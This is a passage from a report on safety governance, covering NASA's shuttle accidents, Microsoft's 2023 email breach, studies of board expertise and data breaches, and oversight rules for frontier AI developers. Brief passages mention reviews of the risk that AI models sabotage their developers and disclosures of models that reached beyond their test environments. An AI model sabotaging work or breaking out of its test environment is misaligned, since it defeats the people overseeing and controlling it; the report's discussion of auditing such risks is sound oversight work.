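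The specialists did not all agree. An expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles told managers to expect only minor repairs. The assessment team's own software predicted damage deeper than the tiles, but the engineers thought the prediction was too high. They were using the software far outside its limits, since the foam was about 640 times the volume of the pieces in the test data. Managers heard the results in a three-minute slot. They can fairly say that nobody presented them with a finding that Columbia was in danger, but the analysis was so uncertain partly because they had refused the pictures.

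Ham reportedly said that NASA could not do anything about damage even if it saw some, but nobody had checked whether that was true. After the accident, NASA worked out that the crew could have stretched their supplies until 15 February and that a second shuttle, Atlantis, could have been ready by 10 February. A rescue would have needed an early spacewalk and round-the-clock work with no delays, and it would have exposed another crew to the same risk from foam. NASA might have decided against it, but without pictures nobody had the chance to consider it.

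### An authority outside the programme

After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission asked for a safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office, but its head mainly set policy and gave advice. Most safety staff elsewhere in the agency still got their funding from the programmes they were checking.

In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a stronger measure, an independent technical authority. This is a group of engineers responsible for a dangerous system's technical standards, and a project needs their consent to depart from those standards. At NASA, only this group would grant waivers. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Warwick, reporting for Flightglobal,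 quotes one of the investigators, Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

With such an authority in place, Mulloy could not have waived the launch restriction six times. Booster managers also could not have decided for themselves that O-ring damage was not an anomaly, a decision that kept the damage out of reports to Aldrich. The effect on Columbia is harder to predict. The authority would have ruled on whether earlier foam strikes were only a maintenance problem, but its listed powers do not include ordering photographs. The investigators said, though, that an independent safety body should be able to intervene after launch.

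A project that needs a technical authority's consent stops until the authority gives it. An advisory safety team might study the same problem and reach the same view as the authority, but the project continues unless a manager acts on the team's advice. The difference matters most when specialists are quiet. The safety staff who sat silently through meetings about Columbia held nothing up, but if a technical authority had been silent, a necessary approval would have been missing.

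The investigators took the idea of independent approval partly from the US Navy, whose ships had accumulated more than 5,500 years of reactor operation without a reactor accident. They also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Neither record proves that independent approval prevented failures. The Navy's record could also reflect other practices, such as having the head of its reactor programme serve at least eight years, and military and commercial launches differ in more than who checks them.

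### What NASA did with the proposal

NASA accepted the recommendation and agreed in its own review that its safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence". The investigators asked NASA only to produce a detailed plan before shuttles flew again. SpaceNews reported that Sean O'Keefe, then NASA's Administrator, called the new authority one of the most difficult organisational changes the investigators had proposed, and appointed a retired admiral, Walter Cantrell, to help set it up.

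By 2005 NASA had issued warrants to senior engineers, giving each of them authority over a technical field. Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005) lists an independently funded authority among the changes NASA said it had made. The magazine's *Risky Business* (2005) reports that, under the authority's principles, it acts as an individual, not an organisation. This makes it harder for an objection to get lost in a committee.

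Michael Griffin, who succeeded O'Keefe in 2005, replaced the warrants within about a year. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes the later arrangement, with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, and presents it as carrying out the 2003 recommendation. It is weaker in one respect, because a project manager who disagrees with a technical authority may proceed at risk while the dispute goes up both chains of command, as far as the Administrator if necessary.

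| | Advisory safety team | Authority proposed in 2003 | NASA's later arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can block | Nothing | Waivers of technical standards, and launches it has not verified | Waivers in its own field, subject to appeal |
| Who funds it | Often the project it reviews | Headquarters | Sources outside the project |
| Who can overrule it | The project manager, by going ahead | Nobody in the programme; presumably the Administrator | The Administrator, after appeals |

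In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and O'Connor, still head of safety, advised against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA had redesigned more of the tank's foam. Griffin, the head of the agency, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely. One successful flight doesn't show that Griffin judged the odds correctly, but he heard the objection and answered it openly, which nobody at his level had the chance to do before the Challenger launch.

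### Objections to an independent authority

Independent approval takes time. In April 2005, as NASA prepared for its first flight since Columbia, Government Executive reported private complaints about how long engineers were taking to evaluate risks. Wayne Hale, one of the managers who had tried to get pictures of Columbia, now chaired the mission management team and thought the engineers' independent evaluation would keep the programme on track. An authority can avoid much of the delay by setting limits early. NASA had known about the O-ring damage for months before the Challenger launch, and Mulloy's complaint about a last-minute rule was fair only because nobody had written one sooner. For emergencies in orbit, an authority also needs someone on call who can decide within hours.

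Specialists may also be too cautious. People blame them for accidents but rarely for cancelled flights, and an authority without a budget to protect has little reason to accept risk. A status report on SpaceRef criticised NASA for endorsing the Columbia recommendations before checking whether the same money would reduce risk more elsewhere. The usual remedy is an appeal to someone responsible for both safety and the programme, as Griffin was. Appeals have to be fairly rare and on the record, because if an Administrator always sides with the project, the authority can once again only advise.

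The most serious objection is that two people in charge may each rely on the other, much as Equifax's security and IT departments did. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board itself warned that extra layers of protection add complexity, which can cause failures of its own. A company can reduce this danger by having the authority decide whether the system meets the standard and the manager decide whether to go ahead with a system that does. The manager stays accountable for the result even if the authority approves the system. Some managers will still check less carefully, but they can no longer excuse it by saying that checking was someone else's job.

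### Microsoft's old key

In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. They had obtained a secret Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital passes that Microsoft's email service accepts as proof of identity.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a US government panel of officials and outside experts, called the intrusion preventable. The intruders used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand, but the company stopped this work in 2021 after a large outage and did not prioritize automating it, so the old key still worked two years later. The key should have opened only consumer accounts,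 but another flaw let it open business and government accounts.

This was a failure of priorities more than a dispute over one warning. Replacing keys risked another outage that customers would notice at once, while keeping an old key seemed harmless until somebody stole it. The panel found that Microsoft's culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management", based partly on a comparison with Google, Amazon and Oracle, which described their own, better protections. Although those companies compete with Microsoft, the most damaging facts came from Microsoft itself.

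The panel also criticised what Microsoft told its customers. In September 2023 the company published a likely explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. It soon found that it had no evidence for this explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the panel. Microsoft had argued that the errors were "not material", but they left customers wrongly believing that the company knew how the theft had happened.

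The Cyber Safety Review Board asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms, with dates, and to hold leaders at every level accountable for it. It also suggested they consider delaying new features until security had substantially improved.

Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative, a security programme, in November 2023, and it expanded the programme in May 2024. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, much as Bill Gates had in 2002. The company tied part of senior executives' pay to progress on security and appointed deputy security chiefs for its main engineering divisions. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem in the panel's report.

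Tying pay to security gives executives a reason to care about it, but it does not by itself let a specialist block a decision. Under a technical authority like the one proposed for NASA, suspending key replacement would have needed a waiver from someone outside the business that ran the service, who could have set an end date. The panel relied on closer attention from the chief executive and the board, and did not ask for such an authority. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the panel's members in January 2025, so much of the work of checking on the reforms fell to Microsoft's own directors.

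## Do expert directors and board committees reduce harm?

After a serious failure, companies often create a board committee for the subject or appoint directors with expertise in it. Boeing did both after the 737 MAX crashes and still had the 2024 accident. One company's history cannot show whether such changes work, so researchers have compared thousands of companies, mostly by counting data breaches. On balance, their results favour directors and executives with technical experience, but the evidence for committees is weaker.

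### Which committee has the job

At most large American companies, the audit committee oversees technology risk as well as the accounts. A review of S&P 500 proxy statements, the documents shareholders receive before they vote, by the accounting firm EY found that the audit committee was the main overseer of cybersecurity in 75% of cases (Henderson, Smith and Edgerton, *How Boards Can Enhance Technology Oversight to Unlock Potential*). Among financial companies, however, 42% of boards give cybersecurity to a risk committee. NC State found that financial companies also favor risk committees for overseeing risk in general.

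Separate technology committees are less common. EY's later review, *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026), found them on 17% of S&P 500 boards, up from 15% in 2022. In finance they often concentrate on strategy and investment, and at information technology companies mainly on cybersecurity. Boards can find these committees hard to close, so one board gave its committee an end date. An industrial company dissolved its committee and returned the subject to the full board.

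Few boards have created a committee just for AI. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) puts the share at 6%, according to Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026). Adding AI to an existing committee's duties is more common. In 2025, 20% of S&P 500 companies listed AI among those duties, up from 6% a year earlier.

The share is higher among the largest companies. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reviewed the S&P 100's 2025 proxy statements in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). It found that 54% disclosed board oversight of AI, and 63% of those, or about a third of all the companies, had assigned it to a committee. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) puts the figure for the Fortune 100 at nearly half. Among Fortune 100 companies that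 name a committee, 44% name the audit committee, according to EY (2025). Smaller companies disclose much less. ISS, another voting adviser, found in *Mind the Governance Gap* that only 245 of 3,048 American companies, or 8%, disclosed any board oversight of AI.

All these surveys count disclosures, so they miss a board that discusses AI every month without telling shareholders. The firms that ran them also sell audits, advice or ratings, and benefit if boards feel they are behind.

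Figures on directors' expertise are even harder to compare. Henderson and Smith found that the share of S&P 500 companies crediting at least one director with AI experience rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. A report quoted by Axios found AI expertise on only 13% of S&P 500 boards. A company can credit a director with "experience" who would not qualify as an expert under a stricter definition. Even on EY's count, only 5% of individual directors have AI experience. In a McKinsey survey, 66% of directors said their boards had little or no knowledge of AI.

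### Why better-run companies can report more breaches

*Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2017) was one of the first studies to look at committees and executives together. After adjusting for size, debt, industry and other differences, it found that companies with a board technology committee had nearly three times the odds of reporting a breach, which seems to show that committees do harm. The sample covered S&P 1500 companies from 2005 to 2013, and companies reported a breach in 127 of its 9,633 firm-years (a firm-year is one company observed for one year).

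The committees probably did not cause break-ins. Researchers can count only the breaches that companies notice and disclose. Suppose hackers break into 100 companies in each of two groups of 1,000. The first group has good monitoring and detects 90 of its breaches, while the second detects 50. If every company discloses what it finds, the first group reports a breach rate of 9% and the second 5%. To a researcher who sees only the reports, good monitoring would appear to nearly double the risk. The first group would have to cut its actual breaches from 100 to about 56 to report the same rate as the second.

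Haislip and colleagues predicted their result and explain it this way. But detection rates would have to differ greatly to account for all of it. If companies with committees detected 90% of their breaches, the others would have to detect only about 31%. A gap that large is possible, since Marriott took four years to discover the hackers in Starwood's reservation system.

Another reason to doubt the committee result is that it depends on about five breaches. With two fewer, companies with committees would have had the same raw breach rate as everyone else. The paper also reports no breaches at companies that had both a technology committee and a chief executive or finance chief trained in IT. But there were at most 40 such firm-years, and at the sample's average rate, the expected number of breaches in them was only about half of one.

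Haislip and colleagues also looked at executives separately. Companies had about 70% higher odds of reporting a breach if their chief executive had an IT background, but less than half the odds if their chief financial officer did. Both estimates were borderline statistically significant. They attribute the first result to better detection and the second to better prevention. Both explanations are plausible, but breach counts cannot show that expertise fails if higher and lower counts are both taken as evidence that it works.

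In 2021 the same three researchers published a larger study, *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, covering 2005 to 2017. This time, IT expertise in chief executives was associated with fewer breaches, the reverse of the earlier result. Having a CIO in the top management team, which made no measurable difference in the earlier version, was also associated with fewer breaches of every type. Only the result for chief financial officers stayed the same. Because the finding on chief executives changed direction between versions, it is weak evidence for a board choosing a chief executive.

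### Committees that follow breaches

Companies also strengthen oversight because something has gone wrong. Research summarised in the American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* found that companies with past breaches were more likely to write IT duties into the audit committee's charter. A researcher comparing companies will therefore find that breaches and stronger oversight occur together, even if the oversight prevents many later attacks.

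Frank's doctoral dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, examined this problem with a far larger sample of 70,606 firm-years from 2004 to 2021, including 1,080 breaches. In a simple comparison, most types of committee and expert director were associated with more breaches, which Frank attributes to companies reacting to incidents. Frank then compared each company with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between companies, such as holding data that criminals especially want. In this comparison, companies had significantly fewer breaches when they had a cybersecurity committee.

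This is the most encouraging result for committees, but it could also arise because companies tend to create committees after breaches. For example, a company might suffer a breach in 2015, create a committee in 2016 and have no more breaches up to 2021. The committee would appear to have worked, but Frank's sample has only about one breach for every 65 firm-years, so the company would probably have had no breaches in those six years anyway. A fairer test would compare it with a similar company that suffered a breach in 2015 and did not create a committee.

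### Directors and executives with technical experience

Studies of individual directors give clearer results. *Asymmetric Learning Effects of Chief Information Officer Outside Board Appointments* follows CIOs and their companies from 2005 to 2022, with 17,227 yearly observations. Companies that appointed another company's CIO as a director were significantly less likely to suffer a breach afterwards. They benefited when the CIO's employer took security seriously, and also when that employer had suffered a breach, perhaps because the CIO had learned from that breach.

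The CIO's own employer, however, became significantly more likely to suffer a breach. The researchers suggest that these CIOs work hard at teaching and solving problems for the board they join, bring little back to their employer, and still have a full-time job there. The extra risk was smaller if the employer had a CISO in its top management team. When a company recruits a serving CIO to its board, the added risk at the CIO's employer may therefore offset part of the benefit, and total harm may fall by much less than one would infer from the recruiting company's record.

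*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* measures expertise by the share of directors with an IT-related degree at American public companies from 2010 to 2021. Companies with a higher share had fewer attacks, especially those that exploit human mistakes, such as phishing. Their breaches also exposed fewer records and cost less. Better detection would raise the number of reported breaches, so it cannot explain these results.

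It is harder to rule out that well-run companies both hire directors with IT training and have good security. The study tries to rule this out using state breach-disclosure laws, which changed the local supply of these directors, but the laws can also change how many breaches companies report. It is also unclear what the directors did. They did not increase IT spending, and the study's evidence of a stronger security culture is that companies wrote more about the subject in their annual reports, which they can do without becoming safer.

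Company size may also matter. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026) covers Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. Chief executives who had worked in IT and boards that shared directors with technology companies were both associated with a lower risk of a breach in the larger companies than in the smaller ones, and each had a stronger effect where the other was present. A director's advice may help more at a company with the staff and money to act on it.

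In all these studies, companies chose their own directors and executives. An experiment would have to assign expert directors to boards at random, which no company is likely to accept.

### Expertise and profit

The best-known figure in favour of technically knowledgeable boards concerns profit. In *Digitally Savvy Boards*, Woerner describes research by an MIT centre supported by about seventy member organisations, including banks, insurers and consultancies. The researchers searched the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 American listed companies, each with more than $1 billion in revenue, for 162 words related to newer technologies. They called a board "digitally and AI savvy" if at least three directors qualified, and 26% of boards did. Return on equity, a measure of profit relative to shareholders' money, averaged 10.9 percentage points above their industry for companies with savvy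 boards and 3.8 points below it for the rest.

A gap of nearly 15 points is too large to attribute to a few directors. The companies with savvy boards were also much larger than their rivals, and a large, successful company can recruit almost any director it wants. Higher profit is also not evidence of less harm, because a company can raise its profit for years by spending too little on safety.

The measure is also unstable. In 2019, the centre's original list of keywords identified 24% of boards as savvy, and their companies performed better. By 2024, the same list identified 72%, and the link with performance had disappeared. The link returned when the researchers changed the keywords. They reasonably conclude that boards must keep up with new technology, but directors may also have added fashionable terms to their biographies much faster than they learned what the terms mean.

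### What experts do differently in the boardroom

In *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) examine how an expert might make a difference, which breach counts cannot show. They interviewed 20 directors, five of whom had worked in cybersecurity, and 18 security executives and consultants. All five expert directors said that expertise substantially affected the questions directors asked, as did 12 of the 13 executives and consultants whose views the researchers classified. Only three of 13 non-expert directors agreed.

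The expert directors said that other directors often took their questions from published lists and could not follow up on the answers. One described a typical security briefing as "a dialogue of the deaf". At one company, the CISO gave the board a list of questions to ask the CISO. Lowry and colleagues call this circular governance, because the person under review sets the terms of the review.

Two of the cases show the difference between directors with and without expertise. In the first, an expert director proposed an independent review of the company's security. When the other directors asked what the worry was, the expert replied that they couldn't know without a review. The company's CISO later admitted that the review would not have happened without the expert and that it led to real improvements. In the second, a director without expertise volunteered to meet the CIO and CISO every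 two months. The CIO regarded these meetings as three or four hours of training for the director.

Expert directors were also more suspicious of what managers told them. One CISO recalled a former CIO's standing instruction to present performance to the board in the best possible light. The researchers then surveyed 33 more CISOs, whose median estimate was that 40% of CISOs filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. Most non-expert directors thought this was unlikely. If the CIO edits the slides, a CISO who reports to directors in person is a less independent source than the organisation chart suggests.

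The study did not measure whether expert boards had fewer breaches. Its participants came through referrals, only five of the directors were experts, and security professionals may favour giving their own profession more board seats. The CISO's account of the independent review is more convincing than the general opinions, because the CISO was admitting that their own programme had needed outside pressure.

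### Does every board need a technical expert?

In 2022 the SEC proposed that companies disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise, much as they already do for financial expertise, arguing that investors would find this relevant. The proposal was controversial, and the SEC left it out of the final rule in 2023. It might have embarrassed boards without an expert, though it would not have forced them to appoint one. When Lowry and colleagues checked 1,000 randomly chosen companies from the Russell 3000, an index of most American listed companies, all of them disclosed a financial expert on the board, but only 14.7% disclosed a director with cybersecurity or related experience.

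Supporters of expert directors point to finance, where many studies link experts on audit committees to more reliable accounts. *Effective Governance and Board Oversight in a Globalized Information Environment* (Dziwa, 2023) says that at least one audit committee member should ideally be a Certified Information Systems Auditor. ISACA published the article and issues that certificate. The comparison with finance is useful but imperfect, because accounting has detailed common rules and an outside auditor checks the results every year.

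Opponents argue that a board seat is too valuable to give to someone who can contribute on only one subject. One director told Lowry and colleagues, "we're in the judgment business, we're not in the expertise business". Another thought that someone who was an expert five years ago might not be one today. Some institutional investors told EY that adding a technical expert may not be the best approach, and that they look instead at directors' training and access to outside advice. Technology executives worried that a narrow specialist would interfere in their work, although they are also the people the specialist would question.

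The usual alternative to an expert director is an outside adviser. Experts in the interviews objected that a board without technical knowledge cannot tell which consultant to hire or whether the work is any good. This is a fair objection to relying only on consultants, but it applies less when a consultant does a narrow job with a visible result. For example, if a consultant tests whether a hospital can restore its patient records, a director needs no technical background to understand that the test failed.

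The failures at TSB and the HSE suggest that the case for a compulsory expert is weak. The most useful question at TSB required only arithmetic. Two members of the HSE's committee had led IT in large organisations, yet the committee still followed a plan that made no real difference to the risk. An expert is most valuable when a company depends heavily on one technology and its board needs to ask follow-up questions about the answers it receives. Such a company should look for someone who has recently run security or engineering, and should consider how a serving executive's absence may harm that person's employer.

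### Deferring to the expert

Some non-expert directors told Lowry and colleagues that a board with an expert might rely too much on that person or feel safer than it was. NACD similarly warns that a director with cybersecurity experience can become a "crutch". MIT Sloan Management Review's *One CISO Can't Fill Your Board's Cybersecurity Gaps* argues for raising the whole board's knowledge instead of relying on one appointment.

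There is little direct evidence that other directors leave technology questions to the expert. One non-expert director said that everyone on the board kept asking questions after an expert joined. But the MIT research gives the worry some support. In 2019, companies with only one or two digitally savvy directors performed no better than those with none. A board chair told the researchers that when the board had two such directors, "they talked mostly to each other", but that technology became part of every discussion once there were three.

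A board without an expert also defers to somebody, usually the CISO, whose work it is supposed to judge. Deferring to an independent expert director is safer, because the director did not build the security programme and has less reason to defend it. It is riskier when the director speaks confidently about a field they left years ago, or a related field they never worked in, and nobody else in the room can tell that their knowledge is outdated or incomplete.

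Audit committees deal with a similar problem by requiring at least one member to be a financial expert and all members to be able to read a set of accounts, so that they can follow an argument between the expert and the chief financial officer. A board could similarly train every director to follow the reasons behind a security decision. NACD also recommends regular outside tests and recovery exercises, with the results described in terms of the business services at risk. The chair can ask the expert to speak last, so that the other directors have to form a view of those results first.

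## What are AI developers' boards now asked to do?

Few boards have a committee just for AI. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have more reason than most to want one, because their main product is also their main technology risk. In 2022, researchers began proposing how these companies should divide responsibility for that risk. The European Union, three American states and the White House have each since added rules or requests.

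### The three lines at an AI developer

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, observed that it was often unclear whether researchers, lawyers or governance staff were responsible for managing risk at an AI company. Banks had an established way to assign this responsibility, the Three Lines Model, which separates the people who run risks, the people who advise and challenge them, and internal audit. Schuett found no sign in public documents that any AI lab or big technology company had adopted the model, although the big technology companies did have internal auditors.

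Schuett puts the researchers and product teams in the first line. The person who leads a research project or manages a product is responsible for its risks, and responsibility then rises through middle managers to the executive in charge of research or technology. In a voice assistant, for example, whoever leads the work on the speech model is responsible for that part. These people must look for dangers, estimate how likely and serious they are, reduce them (for instance, by restricting who can use a model) and tell the board what they found. A chief risk officer reports separately to the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so directors can compare that account with the researchers' own.

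This gives each risk an owner with real authority, since the head of research has a large say in what the company trains, but that person may also gain more than anyone from the training. Critics of the three lines of defence model, whose work Schuett reviews, found the same weakness in finance, where staff who took risks had incentives to favour profit, and the second line was too close to them and often lacked the skill to challenge them. A second-line team may also see only what the first line chooses to show it. AI developers employ safety researchers who understand the models well, so skill is probably a smaller problem for them than independence.

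Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines model reduces harm. Its popularity is weak evidence that it works, because many companies adopted it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% of those who knew of the model said their organisation followed it. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at German multinationals found that managers of audited business units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. However, the sample is small, and managers may simply feel safer after passing an audit.

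### Building an internal audit function

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) concentrates on internal audit. In the strict sense, this means the third line, a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The term is also used loosely for any check by a company's own staff, such as a test of a model by another team.

A team of this second kind could find safety practices that do not work and give directors a more accurate picture of the risk. It could also take reports from whistleblowers, which would help an engineer who thinks a risk estimate is too low but has not seen anyone break a rule. COSO's withdrawn draft left that case unclear. Schuett accepts that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on auditors being able to recognise bad practices.

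*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices involved in the proposal and their trade-offs. A company must first decide what its auditors will examine.

| What auditors examine | A question they might answer | How soon the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests for dangerous capabilities show what the model can really do? | Quickly, as people find new ways around its safeguards | High |
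| The systems around it | Would staff notice someone stealing the model? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Has anyone released a model without the required safety approval? | Slowest | Low |

A company that wants to look well governed for little money will choose a governance audit. Gomez and colleagues warn that such an audit can find no problems while technical protections are failing, citing Equifax as an example. Equifax's own auditors did find its patching problems but never followed up, so an AI developer should budget for a follow-up audit as well as the first.

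The next choice is whether to staff internal audit in-house or hire an outside firm. An in-house team knows the company and can work within its security systems, but outsiders may not believe its findings, and a safety researcher who moves into audit might end up judging controls they helped to design. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it knows less about the technology, may hope to sell the company other services, and needs to see secrets the company would prefer not to share. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive on the staff brings in specialists for particular jobs. A company can also change its arrangement later. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

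How much access auditors should have is harder to settle. They can read policies and organisation charts with little risk. They learn more from internal reports, interviews and incident records, and most from test results, logs and code, which a thief would also want. In 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risk of sabotage by its models. According to Gomez and colleagues, the review rested mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions, and much less on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. This protects secrets, but the party under review provides the proof, as when TSB relied on a letter from its supplier, although METR was at least able to recognise a weak answer.

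Audits can also come too late. Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between audits. Quarterly audits would keep up better but would take staff away from the safety work that auditors are meant to check. As a compromise, the paper proposes yearly audits of governance and stable systems, with rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. If a launch is two weeks away, a board that wants the results of a rapid review first would have to postpone it.

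### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's arrangements for AI developers include something close to the three lines. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning that the models' most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. These companies must assess and reduce that risk. They can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they are doing so. Commitment 8 of the Code's safety and security chapter covers who is responsible for what.

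A company that signs the code must define four responsibilities and allocate them across its organisation. The code describes an arrangement that it presumes to be good enough:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, who pass parts of it to managers below them.
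- **Support and monitoring** belongs to a different executive, for example a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as a chief audit executive, who tells the board or other independent body whether the company's processes are adequate, with help from internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones.

The code therefore names the board but accepts a substitute. It also keeps the monitoring executive out of research and product development, which directly addresses the problem that critics found in finance. The provision on assurance is looser. Gomez and colleagues note that companies may decide how to staff and structure assurance, so one company might have a team examine its code and logs while another has two people read policy documents once a year.

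Commitment 8 also covers resources and culture. People with these responsibilities need enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company's incentives should discourage excessive risk-taking. A safety team needs computing power to test a large model, and product teams at most AI developers want the same machines.

Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

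The Act itself is compulsory. Its duties for these developers began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaches of the Act, not of the code. A signatory that ignored Commitment 8 would lose its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act. Meta, which did not sign the code, already has to find another way.

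### State laws in America

California, New York and Illinois leave much more for developers to decide. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, which sets out which model capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff carry it out, but the law does not specify which practices to use. A developer must follow its published framework or risk penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law therefore requires a developer to involve its directors, for example in a review, only if the developer has committed to this in its framework.

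SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on safety an anonymous way to report serious dangers. At least once a quarter, developers must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. According to Boeing's shareholders, its employees had no such route to the board before the 737 MAX crashes.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as the payments news site The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law requires an outside audit. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. New York and Illinois place the main duties on the company,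 which can decide how much of this work reaches its directors.

These laws could affect directors of Delaware companies most through the courts, which treat knowing breaches of the law more strictly than business risks. Before 2026, an American developer that neglected its own safety policy was mostly taking a business risk. Now a director who learns that the company is violating its published framework and knowingly does nothing could face the kind of claim Blue Bell's directors faced over food safety.

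### The White House Accord

The most direct request to directors is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the term he wants federal agencies to use for AI. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) describes press reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the idea and circulated the draft. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch at which the others agreed to it. Meta had refused the EU's code a year earlier. The Accord lists similar roles to those in the code, but does not have the European Commission's backing.

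The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". The base layer is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that this wording follows several disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models that reached beyond their test environments.

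Each company should also empower an internal team to ensure that the controls work and that problems are fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the same controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method, so each company can choose who assesses it and, for now, help decide how. Allowing an "evaluator" widens the choice to organisations such as METR, which, according to Schuett, regards itself as a research organisation and not as an auditor. An evaluator might test a model thoroughly without checking who had the authority to release it.

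The last layer is an independent committee of the board. It should oversee the teams that run the controls, receive reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure the company fixes the problems they find. "Independent" presumably means the members are not executives. That offers limited protection at Meta, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and can replace a director who causes him trouble.

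The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met the six companies, and they agreed on dates.

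*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies' commitments. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

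These steps come in an awkward order. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against, and the directors may well meet before the auditor has found anything. The first meeting could still be useful if the committee uses it to decide what the auditor should examine and to ensure that the report goes to directors without passing through the executives first.

### Is the internal team a second line or internal audit?

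The controls, the outside auditor and the board committee all have obvious counterparts in the Three Lines Model. The internal team is harder to place. Internal auditors check that controls work, and the committee's duty to hear from "internal and external auditors" suggests that the drafters had auditors in mind. But the team must also see that problems get fixed, and according to Crowell & Moring's summary, it fixes them itself. Fixing problems is management's job, since auditors should not assess their own work.

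The December announcement adds to the confusion. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as promising an internal team and an external auditor "to monitor model safety", but monitoring a model is different from checking whether the people who monitor it are doing so properly.

| Role | Three Lines Model | EU code, Commitment 8 | White House Accord |
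|---|---|---|---|
| Running the controls | First line | Executives in charge of research and products, and their managers | Teams that operate the internal controls |
| Advising, monitoring and challenging | Second line | An executive who does not run research or products | Possibly the internal team |
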